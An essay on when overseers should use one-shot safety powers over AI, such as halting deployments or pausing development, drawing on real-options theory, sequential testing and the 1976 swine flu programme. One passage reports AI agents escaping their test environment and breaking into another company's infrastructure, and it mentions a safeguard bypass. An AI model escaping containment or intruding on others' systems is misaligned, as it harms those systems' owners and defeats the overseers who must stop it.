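# When to use a safety power that can be used only once

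## What makes a safety power single-use, and the two ways to mistime it

A safety power is the authority, or just the practical ability, to stop, slow or expose a dangerous activity. Its holder, the overseer, may be a board of directors, a regulator, a government, or a single employee who knows something the public doesn't. An overseer can use most safety powers repeatedly. A food inspector who closes one kitchen on Monday, for example, can close another on Tuesday. But an overseer can use a one-shot power only once, so the hard part is deciding when. The overseer rarely knows how great the danger is and can usually learn more by waiting, but the harm may come first.

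A power can be single-use for three reasons. The first is that use exhausts it, physically or legally. A fire extinguisher empties, and a right to terminate a contract ends with the contract. The second is that the holder loses their position for using it, as when directors lose their seats or an employee loses the job. The third is lost credibility, where the overseer keeps the office and the legal authority but nobody acts on the next warning. Only exhaustion destroys the power itself. Directors who lose their seats leave the same authority to their successors, who may be less willing to use it, and a regulator can slowly regain credibility.

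### What is left after each of four powers

Four powers come up often in AI governance: removing a chief executive, halting a deployment, disclosing information as an insider, and triggering a pause, in which one or many companies temporarily stop developing more capable AI systems. People tend to describe all four as last resorts, but they differ a good deal in how much of the power remains after someone uses it.

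Halting a deployment is the most reusable of these powers. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists commitments that Delaware's attorney general obtained from OpenAI that year. They let a safety committee of the company's nonprofit parent demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the release would fall within the company's own risk thresholds. Nothing in the list limits the committee to one use.

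A government can also largely undo a halt it imposes. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the order eighteen days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that one drawback remains, because the new filter that blocks the reported way around the model's safeguards also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a "fragile truce".

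The order might have damaged the government's credibility. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a misunderstanding, and the company later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the single exploit demonstration at issue. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but even if its account is right, the order did not use up the government's power. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running machines, reports that within weeks OpenAI held back a release at the government's request, though under protest.

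Pauses are harder to repeat, for reasons that have little to do with law. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. Pressure for new tests on both sides of the Cold War ended that moratorium (National Security Archive, 2003), and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In January 1963, President Kennedy declared "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium on testing" in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963). But in the same statement he postponed the underground tests in Nevada while talks went on, with everything kept ready to resume. That August the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. So the first moratorium had used up the open-ended pause that rests on trust, but other kinds of pause were still available.

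A lab that pauses may never regain the ground it loses to those that keep going. Anthropic used this argument against pausing alone in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported the company's position that a halt by a single lab would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed.

A board can formally remove a chief executive more than once, but the power is close to single-use for the directors who exercise it, partly because the decision is easy to reverse. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days. The board kept its powers, but most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Fan and Nguyen, writing on the governance of AI companies, trace the board friction of that period to the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit.

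Disclosure by an insider comes nearest to a power that can be used only once. The insider can't take the information back, and usually loses the access that produced it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Either way, they lost their positions. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he had been OpenAI's technical contact for an outside investigation into a hacking incident involving its AI agents, a job he can no longer do.

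An insider can also make the power somewhat less single-use by choosing whom to tell. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, says the law protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not, as far as he knows, when they go to a private group or the press. Even with a legal claim to their job, the insider could still lose their colleagues' trust.

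### Inspections, graded controls and suspensions

An overseer with a milder instrument faces an easier problem, and some instruments that resemble one-shot powers are really milder ones.

Routine inspection doesn't weaken with use. An evaluator's tenth visit is as easy as the first, and probably more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and pointed to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Inspection stops nothing by itself, but it supplies evidence on which somebody else may decide to stop something.

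A graded control can be applied in steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) build in a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down to isolating it to shutting it off. It also recommends that the people deploying the agent match the response to the severity of the problem. A mistaken first step does little harm, and the stronger steps remain available. OpenAI's safety committee has a graded power, since a halt is only the strongest measure it can require.

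Another option is a reversible suspension, which stops everything at once but can be undone. An act is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would mean losing about as much as was at stake in the first place. By that standard the June 2026 halt was reversible, even with the extra blocked requests. It helped that access was restored in stages, based on evidence about the new filter. Perez finds that current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect planned reopening of this kind. Without it, a suspension can easily become permanent or end for reasons unrelated to safety. Stopping can also cause harm itself. In a chemical plant, for example, an abrupt shutdown can trigger the release that the operators wanted to avoid.

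### Too early and too late

Even with an escalator's stop button, people can err by failing to press it or by pressing it needlessly. In February 2026, a man was caught in the moving steps of an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes. Riders walked past him, and none of them pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. Perez, who describes the case, adds that a rider who presses the button for no reason can injure the others.

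An overseer can use a one-shot power too early by raising a false alarm, where no danger justified using it, or by acting too soon on a real danger. The evidence that would have convinced everyone else may have been a month away, or nobody may yet have been able to make good use of the time gained, which is Amodei's complaint about the 2023 calls for an AI pause. Early use also leaves the overseer without the power if a worse danger turns up. The overseer is too late if the harm has already happened, or if they lost the power while deciding whether to use it.

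These errors arise because acting and waiting can both have irreversible effects, which economists have studied together in environmental policy. A power company that fits filters to its chimneys cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, but a forest killed by the smoke does not come back. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* explains that the unrecoverable spending is a reason to do less and act later, while the permanent damage is a reason to do more and act sooner.

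With a single-use safety power, both the act and the harm it is meant to prevent are irreversible. The overseer could wait for near-certainty if any harm in the meantime could be repaired, or act at the first serious sign if the act could be undone. Since neither is possible, neither policy is safe, and "better safe than sorry" doesn't help the overseer choose between them. The overseer has to weigh the benefit of keeping the decision open until more is known, which economists call option value, against the chance that the harm happens first.

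A late stop achieves less the further the damage has spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one possible sequence for an intervention: detect, understand, decide, intervene. Each step takes time. Once people have acted on a system's harmful output, or its effects have spread into other systems, switching off the source may prevent further damage but doesn't undo the earlier damage. The steps can overlap, though, and people don't always need a complete explanation before they intervene. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

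The available counts suggest that acting too late is more common than acting too early. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. He kept 1,213, and in roughly 80 percent of those nobody stopped the system. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a European Environment Agency volume on health and environmental hazards, Hansen and Tickner note that most of the agency's cases are warnings that nobody acted on. They also reviewed 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and, according to Irish Environment's summary, confirmed only four, including the American swine flu response.

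These figures aren't conclusive. A database of harms will contain many cases where a stop was needed but never made, and hardly any where a stop was needless, because a needless stop leaves no harm to record. The other 84 cases also don't all show that the regulators were right. The evidence showed a real risk in about a third of the 88 cases, and in the rest either it was still unclear whether a risk existed or there were problems in how people had defined it.

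### Updating, expected cost and hazard

Deciding under this kind of uncertainty takes three pieces of arithmetic, and a chemical plant will do to show them. Suppose that 10 plants in every 100 have a cracked valve. A warning light comes on in 80 percent of the plants with a crack and, wrongly, in 20 percent of the sound ones. So it comes on in 8 cracked plants and 18 sound ones, 26 in all. For a manager who sees the light, the probability of a crack has gone from 0.10 to

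8 / (8 + 18) ≈ 0.31

This is the posterior probability, meaning the probability of danger given the evidence so far. It is still well below one half, even though the light is right far more often than wrong, because sound plants are much more common than dangerous ones.

Expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a burst valve costs 40 and closing the plant costs 10, then before the light comes on, never closing has an expected cost of 0.10 × 40 = 4, so closing isn't worth it. After the light comes on, never closing has an expected cost of 0.31 × 40, or about 12, so closing is cheaper. The threshold is the probability of danger above which using the power beats waiting. For a manager who must close the plant today or never, it is 10/40 = 0.25. A manager who can also close it next month has a third option, so the threshold may be different.

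The risk of waiting depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the harm happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. If a cracked valve has a hazard rate of 10 percent a month, its chance of lasting a year is 0.9 to the twelfth power, about 0.28, so the chance of a burst within the year is about 72 percent. If the valve is left alone forever, it is certain to burst. A month without a burst is also some evidence that the valve is sound. Of the 8 cracked plants with the light on, 7.2 on average get through the first month, and all 18 sound ones do, so the probability of a crack in a plant that has had no burst falls from 0.31 to 7.2/25.2, or 0.29. The valve itself has not improved, and a cracked one would probably have lasted the month anyway.

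A limit on hazard can rule out pausing too early as well as too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how to pace AI development, in which a pause must keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and finish before the developer's lead runs out. Starting late cannot undo the months when the hazard was already too high. If the pause starts early, its safety research must still protect later systems, and the less of that protection lasts, the longer the pause must be. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both conditions, a narrow window of 2.3 months. These dates follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

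### The running example

An overseer is watching an AI system and has the power to halt it. The figures are these:

- The system is dangerous with probability 0.3.
- If it is dangerous and nobody ever halts it, it will do harm of 100. The hazard rate is 5 percent: in each month, if the harm has not yet arrived, there is a 5 percent chance that it does.
- A halt before the harm arrives prevents it. The halt costs 20 whether or not there was any danger, and the overseer can use it once.
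- There is no discounting, so a cost next year counts the same as a cost today.

The overseer has to choose the month in which to use the halt, or never use it.

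## Why waiting can be worth more than acting

If the overseer in the running example had to either halt the system today or never halt it, halting would be better. Halting leads to a loss of 20, while never halting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. The probability of danger, 0.3, is therefore above the threshold for halting, 20/100 = 0.2. But the overseer can also wait a month and decide then, which may have a lower expected loss than either option.

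Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying wilderness. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers land that somebody wants to develop before anyone knows how much people will come to value it in its wild state. Because development can be postponed but not undone, leaving the land wild for now has an extra value that a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits misses. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry described the same effect that year. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment, and a chance to learn more before making that commitment.

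Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows how waiting can be worth more than acting, using the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a firm that builds today can expect a profit of $300. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has gone up, can expect $386 in today's money, even though it loses a year of sales. So the firm should wait, and the option to wait is worth $86. If it had to build now or never, it should build now. It should also build now if the factory cost less than $642, because the lost sales would then outweigh the benefit of knowing next year's price before building.

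### The investment rule

Economists call an opportunity like this a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how far a project's value must exceed its cost before an investor should go ahead. In an earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) began with a canal through Everglades National Park. The government could always build the canal later, but it could never repair the ecology afterwards. So it isn't enough for the benefits to match the costs. They have to exceed them by a margin, and the rule gives its size:

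V* = I × β/(β − 1)

Here I is the cost of the project and V* is the value it must reach before the investor commits. The number β is the solution greater than 1 of the equation

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β = r

where r is the yearly interest rate and σ is the volatility, the typical size of a year's random swing in the project's value. The remaining term, δ, is the income that the investor gives up each year by not yet owning the project, as a percentage of its value.

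β describes how heavily to discount a profit that the investor will collect only if the project's value rises far enough. Suppose that the project is worth V today and the investor plans to go ahead when it is first worth C. That may take decades or never happen, so each dollar of profit at that point is worth only (V/C)^β dollars now. With a β of 2, a dollar that depends on the project doubling in value is worth 25 cents.

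If the interest rate and the income rate are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, the term with r − δ vanishes, which leaves 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04. Then β is 2 and V* is 2I, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

We can check this with a project that costs 100 and is worth 100 today. If the investor waits until its value reaches 150, the profit will be 50, which is worth 50 × (100/150)² ≈ 22 now. Waiting for 200 is worth 100 × (100/200)² = 25, and waiting for 300 is worth about 22. So 200 is the best target, and the opportunity is worth 25 even though starting the project today would earn nothing. McDonald and Siegel report the same value, 25 cents per dollar of cost, for an example with different figures.

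The value a project needs to justify investing now rises steeply with volatility, from 1.4 times its cost at 10 percent to 3.7 times at 40 percent. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive because an investor who waits can profit from good news and drop the project after bad news. Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made this approach so well known that Fisher, in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), examined how it relates to the option value that he and Arrow had described.

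### A perfect test in a month

An overseer who halts a system is also making an investment, because the overseer gives up something of value to prevent harm. In the running example, the overseer would give up 20 to prevent an expected harm of 30, which is 1.5 times as much. But the rule that the return should be twice the cost comes from a project with particular figures, and a safety decision needs a threshold calculated from its own.

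Suppose that a perfect test will show in one month whether the system is dangerous. If the system is safe, an overseer who waits for the test pays nothing. If it is dangerous, there is a 5 percent chance that the harm comes first, which adds 0.05 × 100 = 5, and a 95 percent chance that the overseer halts the system in time, which adds 0.95 × 20 = 19. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.3 × (5 + 19) = 7.2

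compared with 20 for halting today. Waiting saves 12.8. There is a 70 percent chance that the system is safe and the overseer avoids a needless halt, which is worth 14, while the extra month of danger costs only 1.2.

The same sum works for any probability of danger p and any monthly hazard rate h. Waiting costs p × (20 + 80h), so it costs the same as halting when

p = 20/(20 + 80h)

This is the new threshold. It falls as the hazard rate rises:

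| Chance that a dangerous system does its harm within the month | Probability of danger above which to halt now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

If a dangerous system is certain to do its harm within the month, waiting for the test is no better than never halting, and the threshold for halting stays at 0.2. In the running example, where the chance of harm within the month is 5 percent, the prospect of a test raises the threshold to 0.83. Even an overseer who thinks the system has a 0.7 probability of being dangerous should then leave it running for another month. This uncomfortable result depends on the test being perfect. Real evidence is noisier, so it is less worth waiting for.

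The argument for waiting assumes that the overseer cannot undo the act, that more information will arrive, that dealing with the harm can wait, and that the power will still be available later. Any of these assumptions can fail. If the overseer might lose the power, that is a reason to act sooner, because the risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate in McDonald and Siegel's model.

### Both choices can be irreversible

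Waiting is attractive in the running example partly because the overseer can't reverse the halt. Suppose the overseer could instead suspend the system during the test and restart it after a clean result. With a 30 percent chance that the halt would have to be permanent, the expected cost would be 6 plus the cost of the suspension. Waiting has an expected cost of 7.2, so suspending is better only if the suspension costs less than 1.2, or 6 percent of the cost of a full halt. That limit is hard to meet for a product with many paying customers but easy to meet for a system that hasn't been released.

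Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice leaves more options open. That isn't always waiting, because the harm a halt would prevent is irreversible too. In Arrow and Fisher's case, the developer should hold off because building rules out preserving the land later, while preserving it still allows building later. A company that is rapidly expanding the use of an AI system is more like the developer than the conservationist, so a regulator could use the same theory to argue for stopping it. When both choices close off options, the overseer has to compare the size of the losses, using the formula to weigh the loss from a needless halt against the chance of harm while waiting.

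Later work qualified the idea that irreversible harm calls for extra caution. In *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), Kolstad found that the permanence of pollution affects today's decision only if people may later want to remove some of it, rather than just emit less. A catastrophe easily meets that condition, because anyone would want to undo it. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich found that the prospect of better science can justify either more caution today or less, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

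The running example leaves out attitudes to risk. It treats a 5 percent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 5, which many people would not do. If the overseer dreads the harm enough to count it as 200, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.69. The overseer's 0.3 is still below that, so the overseer should still wait.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Waiting has no value if nobody learns anything. Without the test, an overseer who delays the halt for a month still has to halt at the end, unless the harm has come first. The expected cost is 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 20 = 21.2, so the delay adds 1.2 and brings no benefit. An overseer who wants to wait should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect and roughly when it will arrive.

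The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which knowledge arrives over time whether or not the land is developed. That is plausible for a forest, which ecologists can study while it stands, but less so for a new technology, because some of its effects appear only when people use it.

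*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Scaling up reveals some of the technology's effects (learning by doing), and the passage of time reveals others (learning by waiting). Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that earlier models included only one kind of learning, with regulators learning by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and by doing in Gans (2025). Learning by doing is risky because the technology may turn out to be dangerous after the company has scaled it up, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a limit on the speed of scaling, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

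The two kinds of learning lead an overseer with a halt to different decisions. If the evidence comes from research that can continue while the system is off, the overseer can halt the system and keep learning, and the only reason to leave it on in the meantime is the benefit of using it. If the evidence comes from use, halting the system also stops the learning, so the overseer may never find out whether the halt was necessary. Learning then requires accepting the hazard of leaving the system on. The 7.2 in the running example already includes a month of that hazard, so learning by use can still be worth the risk when the hazard is low.

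A middle course is to let the system run on a small scale. This reduces the harm it can do, but it also slows learning and may miss rare effects. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also allows for side effects that appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough. Neither a short, large-scale trial nor a long wait without use would reveal those effects.

### How long the harm can wait

An overseer rarely gets to choose when a test arrives. In the running example, waiting for a perfect test is better than halting as long as a dangerous system has less than a 58 percent chance of doing its harm before the result comes in. At a hazard rate of 5 percent a month, the test is worth waiting for if the result will come within a little over 17 months. At 20 percent a month, the limit is just under four months.

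These limits are high because the harm is only five times the loss from halting. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the overseer should wait only while the chance of harm before the result was below about 5 percent, which allows one month of waiting at the original hazard rate. Waiting is therefore worth much less for the extreme harms that people usually have in mind when they discuss pausing AI development.

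Many dangers grow over time, so assuming a constant hazard rate is a simplification. When a danger is growing, the quiet early months make later delay look safer than it will be. An epidemic, for example, may be too small to notice for weeks and then spread faster than anyone can respond.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The American government faced all these difficulties in 1976, when it decided to vaccinate the whole country in response to a swine flu scare that Hansen and Tickner confirmed was a false alarm.

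That January, influenza spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and a recruit who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. On February 12 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the cases, including his. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies against swine flu.

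*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decision at the request of the next health secretary. By March, officials knew of one death and thirteen sick men at Fort Dix, where blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Doctors had looked for the virus in the rest of New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and had found no other case of it passing between people.

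The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on March 10. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, though Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent influenza specialist who attended, thought it very likely. They didn't discuss these figures at the meeting. Five days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. When Mathews had asked about the probability, an official had told him it was "unknown". He took this to mean greater than zero, and thought that was enough to make action politically inevitable.

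The government had to decide whether to order a swine flu vaccine and whether to inject people with it, and only the first decision was urgent. Manufacturers had just finished making the next winter's vaccine and needed a new supply of fertilised eggs to make another. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the roosters were due for slaughter, after which production could not have resumed for several months. So the government had about two weeks to order the vaccine. It could wait to decide whether to inject anyone until the vaccine was ready, which would be summer at the earliest.

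David Sencer, the CDC director, nevertheless combined making and giving the vaccine in a single proposal, which he described as "go or no go". His staff had considered storing the vaccine but rejected the idea. They reasoned that the vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, while the virus makes people ill within days, and they expected air travellers to spread it across the country before clinics could respond. A colleague also warned Sencer how it would look politically if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. At the White House, the deputy budget director, Paul O'Neill, saw no reason to make the president decide twice. On March 24, President Ford announced a plan to produce enough vaccine for everyone in the country.

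In real options terms, making the vaccine bought the government an option, which it used up by vaccinating people. By keeping the vaccine in storage and waiting, the government could have avoided the medical risk of injecting some 200 million people. It would not have saved much money, because the vaccine accounted for $100 million of Sencer's $134 million estimate.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, thought that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies. According to a *New York Times* reporter who attended the March 10 meeting, Alexander wanted to know how far the preparations and the disease would each have to progress before they stopped preparing to immunise everybody and stored the vaccine instead. Nobody gave him an answer, and because he was a mild man with a reputation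 for caution, some of the others barely remembered the exchange. He was not among the experts who met Ford two weeks later.

Vaccinations began on October 1, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine injured someone. By December 16 more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. In that time doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. They also began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had recently received the vaccine, and the government suspended the programme.

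*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 cases of the syndrome nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. Some of those people would have fallen ill anyway. The paper puts the extra risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases among 40 million people. Officials could hardly have learned this before the vaccine was in wide use, because a trial with 10,000 volunteers would have produced, on average, a tenth of an extra case.

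In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it. Sencer could have ordered the vaccine but started vaccinating only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also fault him for concentrating on the worst case when it was always more likely that no pandemic would come. Then the CDC would be injecting millions of healthy people against a disease that nobody had, and every illness that followed an injection would count against the agency.

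Sencer and Donald Millar, who worked on the programme with him at the CDC, defended the decision thirty years later. When lives are at stake, they wrote, "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". They feared that the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. The quiet spring did not reassure them, because in 1918 an army camp had an outbreak in April but widespread outbreaks did not follow until late summer. If swine flu had spread in 1976, they argued, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the risk of paralysis.

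In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006) is less sure. He directed the government's institute for infectious diseases at the time and supported mass vaccination because he thought people needed the vaccine before an epidemic arrived in the autumn. Looking back, he wrote that he and his colleagues may have acted too soon on swine flu and, a few years later, too slowly on AIDS.

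If the choice had been now or never, the defenders would have a very strong case. By January 1977 officials put the risk of dying of Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination at about 1 in 2 million, which would mean 100 deaths if all 200 million Americans had the injection. A repeat of 1918 would kill 500,000, so vaccinating everyone would save lives on average if the chance of a repeat were above 1 in 5,000. Even someone who saw a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, and a 2 percent chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918, would put the combined risk at 1 in 2,500 and vaccinate. This rough calculation counts only deaths, assumes a vaccine that always works, and uses a side-effect risk that nobody knew in March. But it suggests that Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism depends on whether the injections could have waited.

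It isn't clear that the government could have waited for a second swine flu outbreak before starting to vaccinate. Clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people in the programme's busiest week, and at that rate reaching everyone would have taken seven months. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that, with enough vaccine, they could have finished within two months if the disease had reappeared, because a visible threat would have made everybody move faster. They may be right about the public, but two months could still have been too long if the virus had spread as fast as the CDC feared.

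The case for making two decisions doesn't depend on how fast the clinics could work. More than six months passed between Ford's announcement and the first injections, including the Southern Hemisphere's winter, when a new strain of influenza was most likely to spread. Krause and his colleagues watched for it there and elsewhere, but received only scattered reports of swine flu among farmers in the American Midwest. The government had waited without meaning to and obtained the kind of evidence Alexander had asked about. But officials had never agreed on how many months without an outbreak would be enough to change the plan, so they went ahead with it in October.

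## How much evidence is enough

The officials of 1976 faced what statisticians call an optimal stopping problem, in which evidence arrives piece by piece and someone has to choose when to stop waiting for more and act. In the last section, the overseer had a perfect test, so one result was enough. With an imperfect test, the overseer also has to decide how many results to collect, and each one takes another month in which the harm may happen.

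### Testing until the answer is clear

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald, at Columbia University, looked for a cheaper way to inspect factory goods. Inspectors normally fixed the size of their sample beforehand. Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject a batch. After each item, the inspector works out how much more likely the results so far would be from a bad batch than from a good one. The inspector rejects the batch if that ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tests another item.

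Suppose that a monthly test of an AI system raises an alarm with probability 0.6 if the system is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the system is dangerous divided by their probability if it is safe. The ratio starts at 1. Each alarm triples it, and each month without an alarm halves it, because the probability of no alarm is 0.4 for a dangerous system and 0.8 for a safe one. The tester stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower limit, and these limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. For a 5 percent chance of judging a safe system dangerous and a 10 percent chance of judging a dangerous one safe, they are about 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105. Three alarms in a row raise the ratio to 27, so the tester judges the system dangerous. Four months in a row without an alarm lower it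 to 1/16, so the tester judges the system safe. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's test doesn't quite meet an overseer's needs. It leaves out how common dangerous systems are, and it accounts for the effort of each further observation but not for any harm done in the meantime. An inspector can leave a doubtful crate in the warehouse until the tests are finished, but the overseer's system keeps running while the evidence is gathered.

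### Detecting a change

In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied a problem in which delay does damage. A process runs normally until some unknown moment, ν, when it changes, and an observer who sees only noisy readings has to choose a moment, T, to raise the alarm. For an AI system, the change might be an update that makes a safe model dangerous. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the loss that Shiryaev wanted to make as small as possible:

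P(T < ν) + c × E[(T − ν)⁺]

The first term is the probability of a false alarm, one raised before anything has changed. In the second, E[(T − ν)⁺] is the average delay between the change and the alarm, counting a false alarm as zero delay, and c is the weight given to each period of delay. If c is 0.01 per day, a false alarm counts as much as a hundred days of delay. Waiting for more readings makes the first term smaller and the second larger.

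*Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) recounts Shiryaev's proof that the observer should stop when the posterior probability of a change reaches a fixed threshold. The proof assumes that a change which hasn't happened yet is equally likely in every period. Under that assumption, the posterior contains everything about the past that matters for the decision. Two overseers who both put the probability at 0.4 should make the same choice, even if one's estimate climbed steadily and the other's came down after a scare. If the danger grows with time, the threshold changes with time too.

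*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes another version of the problem, in which the observer limits the probability of a false alarm and then minimizes the average delay. For example, stopping only when the posterior probability of a change is at least 0.95 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5 percent. The observer doesn't have to state how harmful a false alarm is, but still has to weigh that harm against delay when choosing the limit, because a limit of 5 percent means a longer delay than a limit of 20 percent.

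A clean record never fully proves that a system is safe if the system can change. For example, a safe system might have a 2 percent chance of turning dangerous each month. If the monthly test described above then gives no warning for years, the probability of danger levels off at about 2 percent.

### The running example with an imperfect test

The running example has something of both problems. The system is either dangerous or safe from the start, as in Wald's, but delay is costly, as in Shiryaev's. The overseer begins with a probability of danger of 0.3 and now has the monthly test, with its alarm probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Getting through a month without harm is also evidence, because a dangerous system has only a 95 percent chance of doing so. After one month with an alarm and no harm, the probability of danger is

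(0.3 × 0.95 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.171/0.311 ≈ 0.55

A second such month takes it to 0.78. If the first month passes with neither alarm nor harm, it falls to 0.17.

To find out whether 0.55 is enough to halt the system, let V(p) be the lowest expected cost the overseer can achieve when the probability of danger is p. The overseer either halts now and pays 20, or waits a month and faces the same choice with a new probability:

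V(p) = the smaller of 20 and 5p + A × V(p_A) + Q × V(p_Q)

The term 5p is the expected harm during the month, because a dangerous system has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 100. A is the chance of an alarm and no harm, 0.57p + 0.2(1 − p), where 0.57 is 0.95 × 0.6. Q is the chance of neither alarm nor harm, 0.38p + 0.8(1 − p). The probability of danger becomes p_A = 0.57p/A after an alarm and p_Q = 0.38p/Q after a quiet month.

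V appears on both sides of the equation, so the way to solve it is to start at the end and work backwards. Suppose first that no more tests are coming. The choice is then now or never, and the threshold is 0.2, as before. Next suppose that exactly one test is left. Near the threshold, the overseer will halt after an alarm, at a cost of 20, and will never halt after a quiet month, at an expected cost of 100 × 0.38p. Waiting for the test therefore costs

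5p + 20 × (0.2 + 0.37p) + 38p = 4 + 50.4p

which equals 20 when p is 0.32. Repeating the step with two tests left, then three, and so on, gives these thresholds:

| Tests still to come | Probability of danger above which to halt now |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| One | 0.32 |
| Two | 0.43 |
| Three | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.58 |

The overseer can gain more by waiting when more tests are still to come, but each extra test adds less than the one before. With a test every month for as long as the system runs, the threshold settles near 0.58. So the overseer should wait after one alarm, at 0.55, and halt after two, at 0.78.

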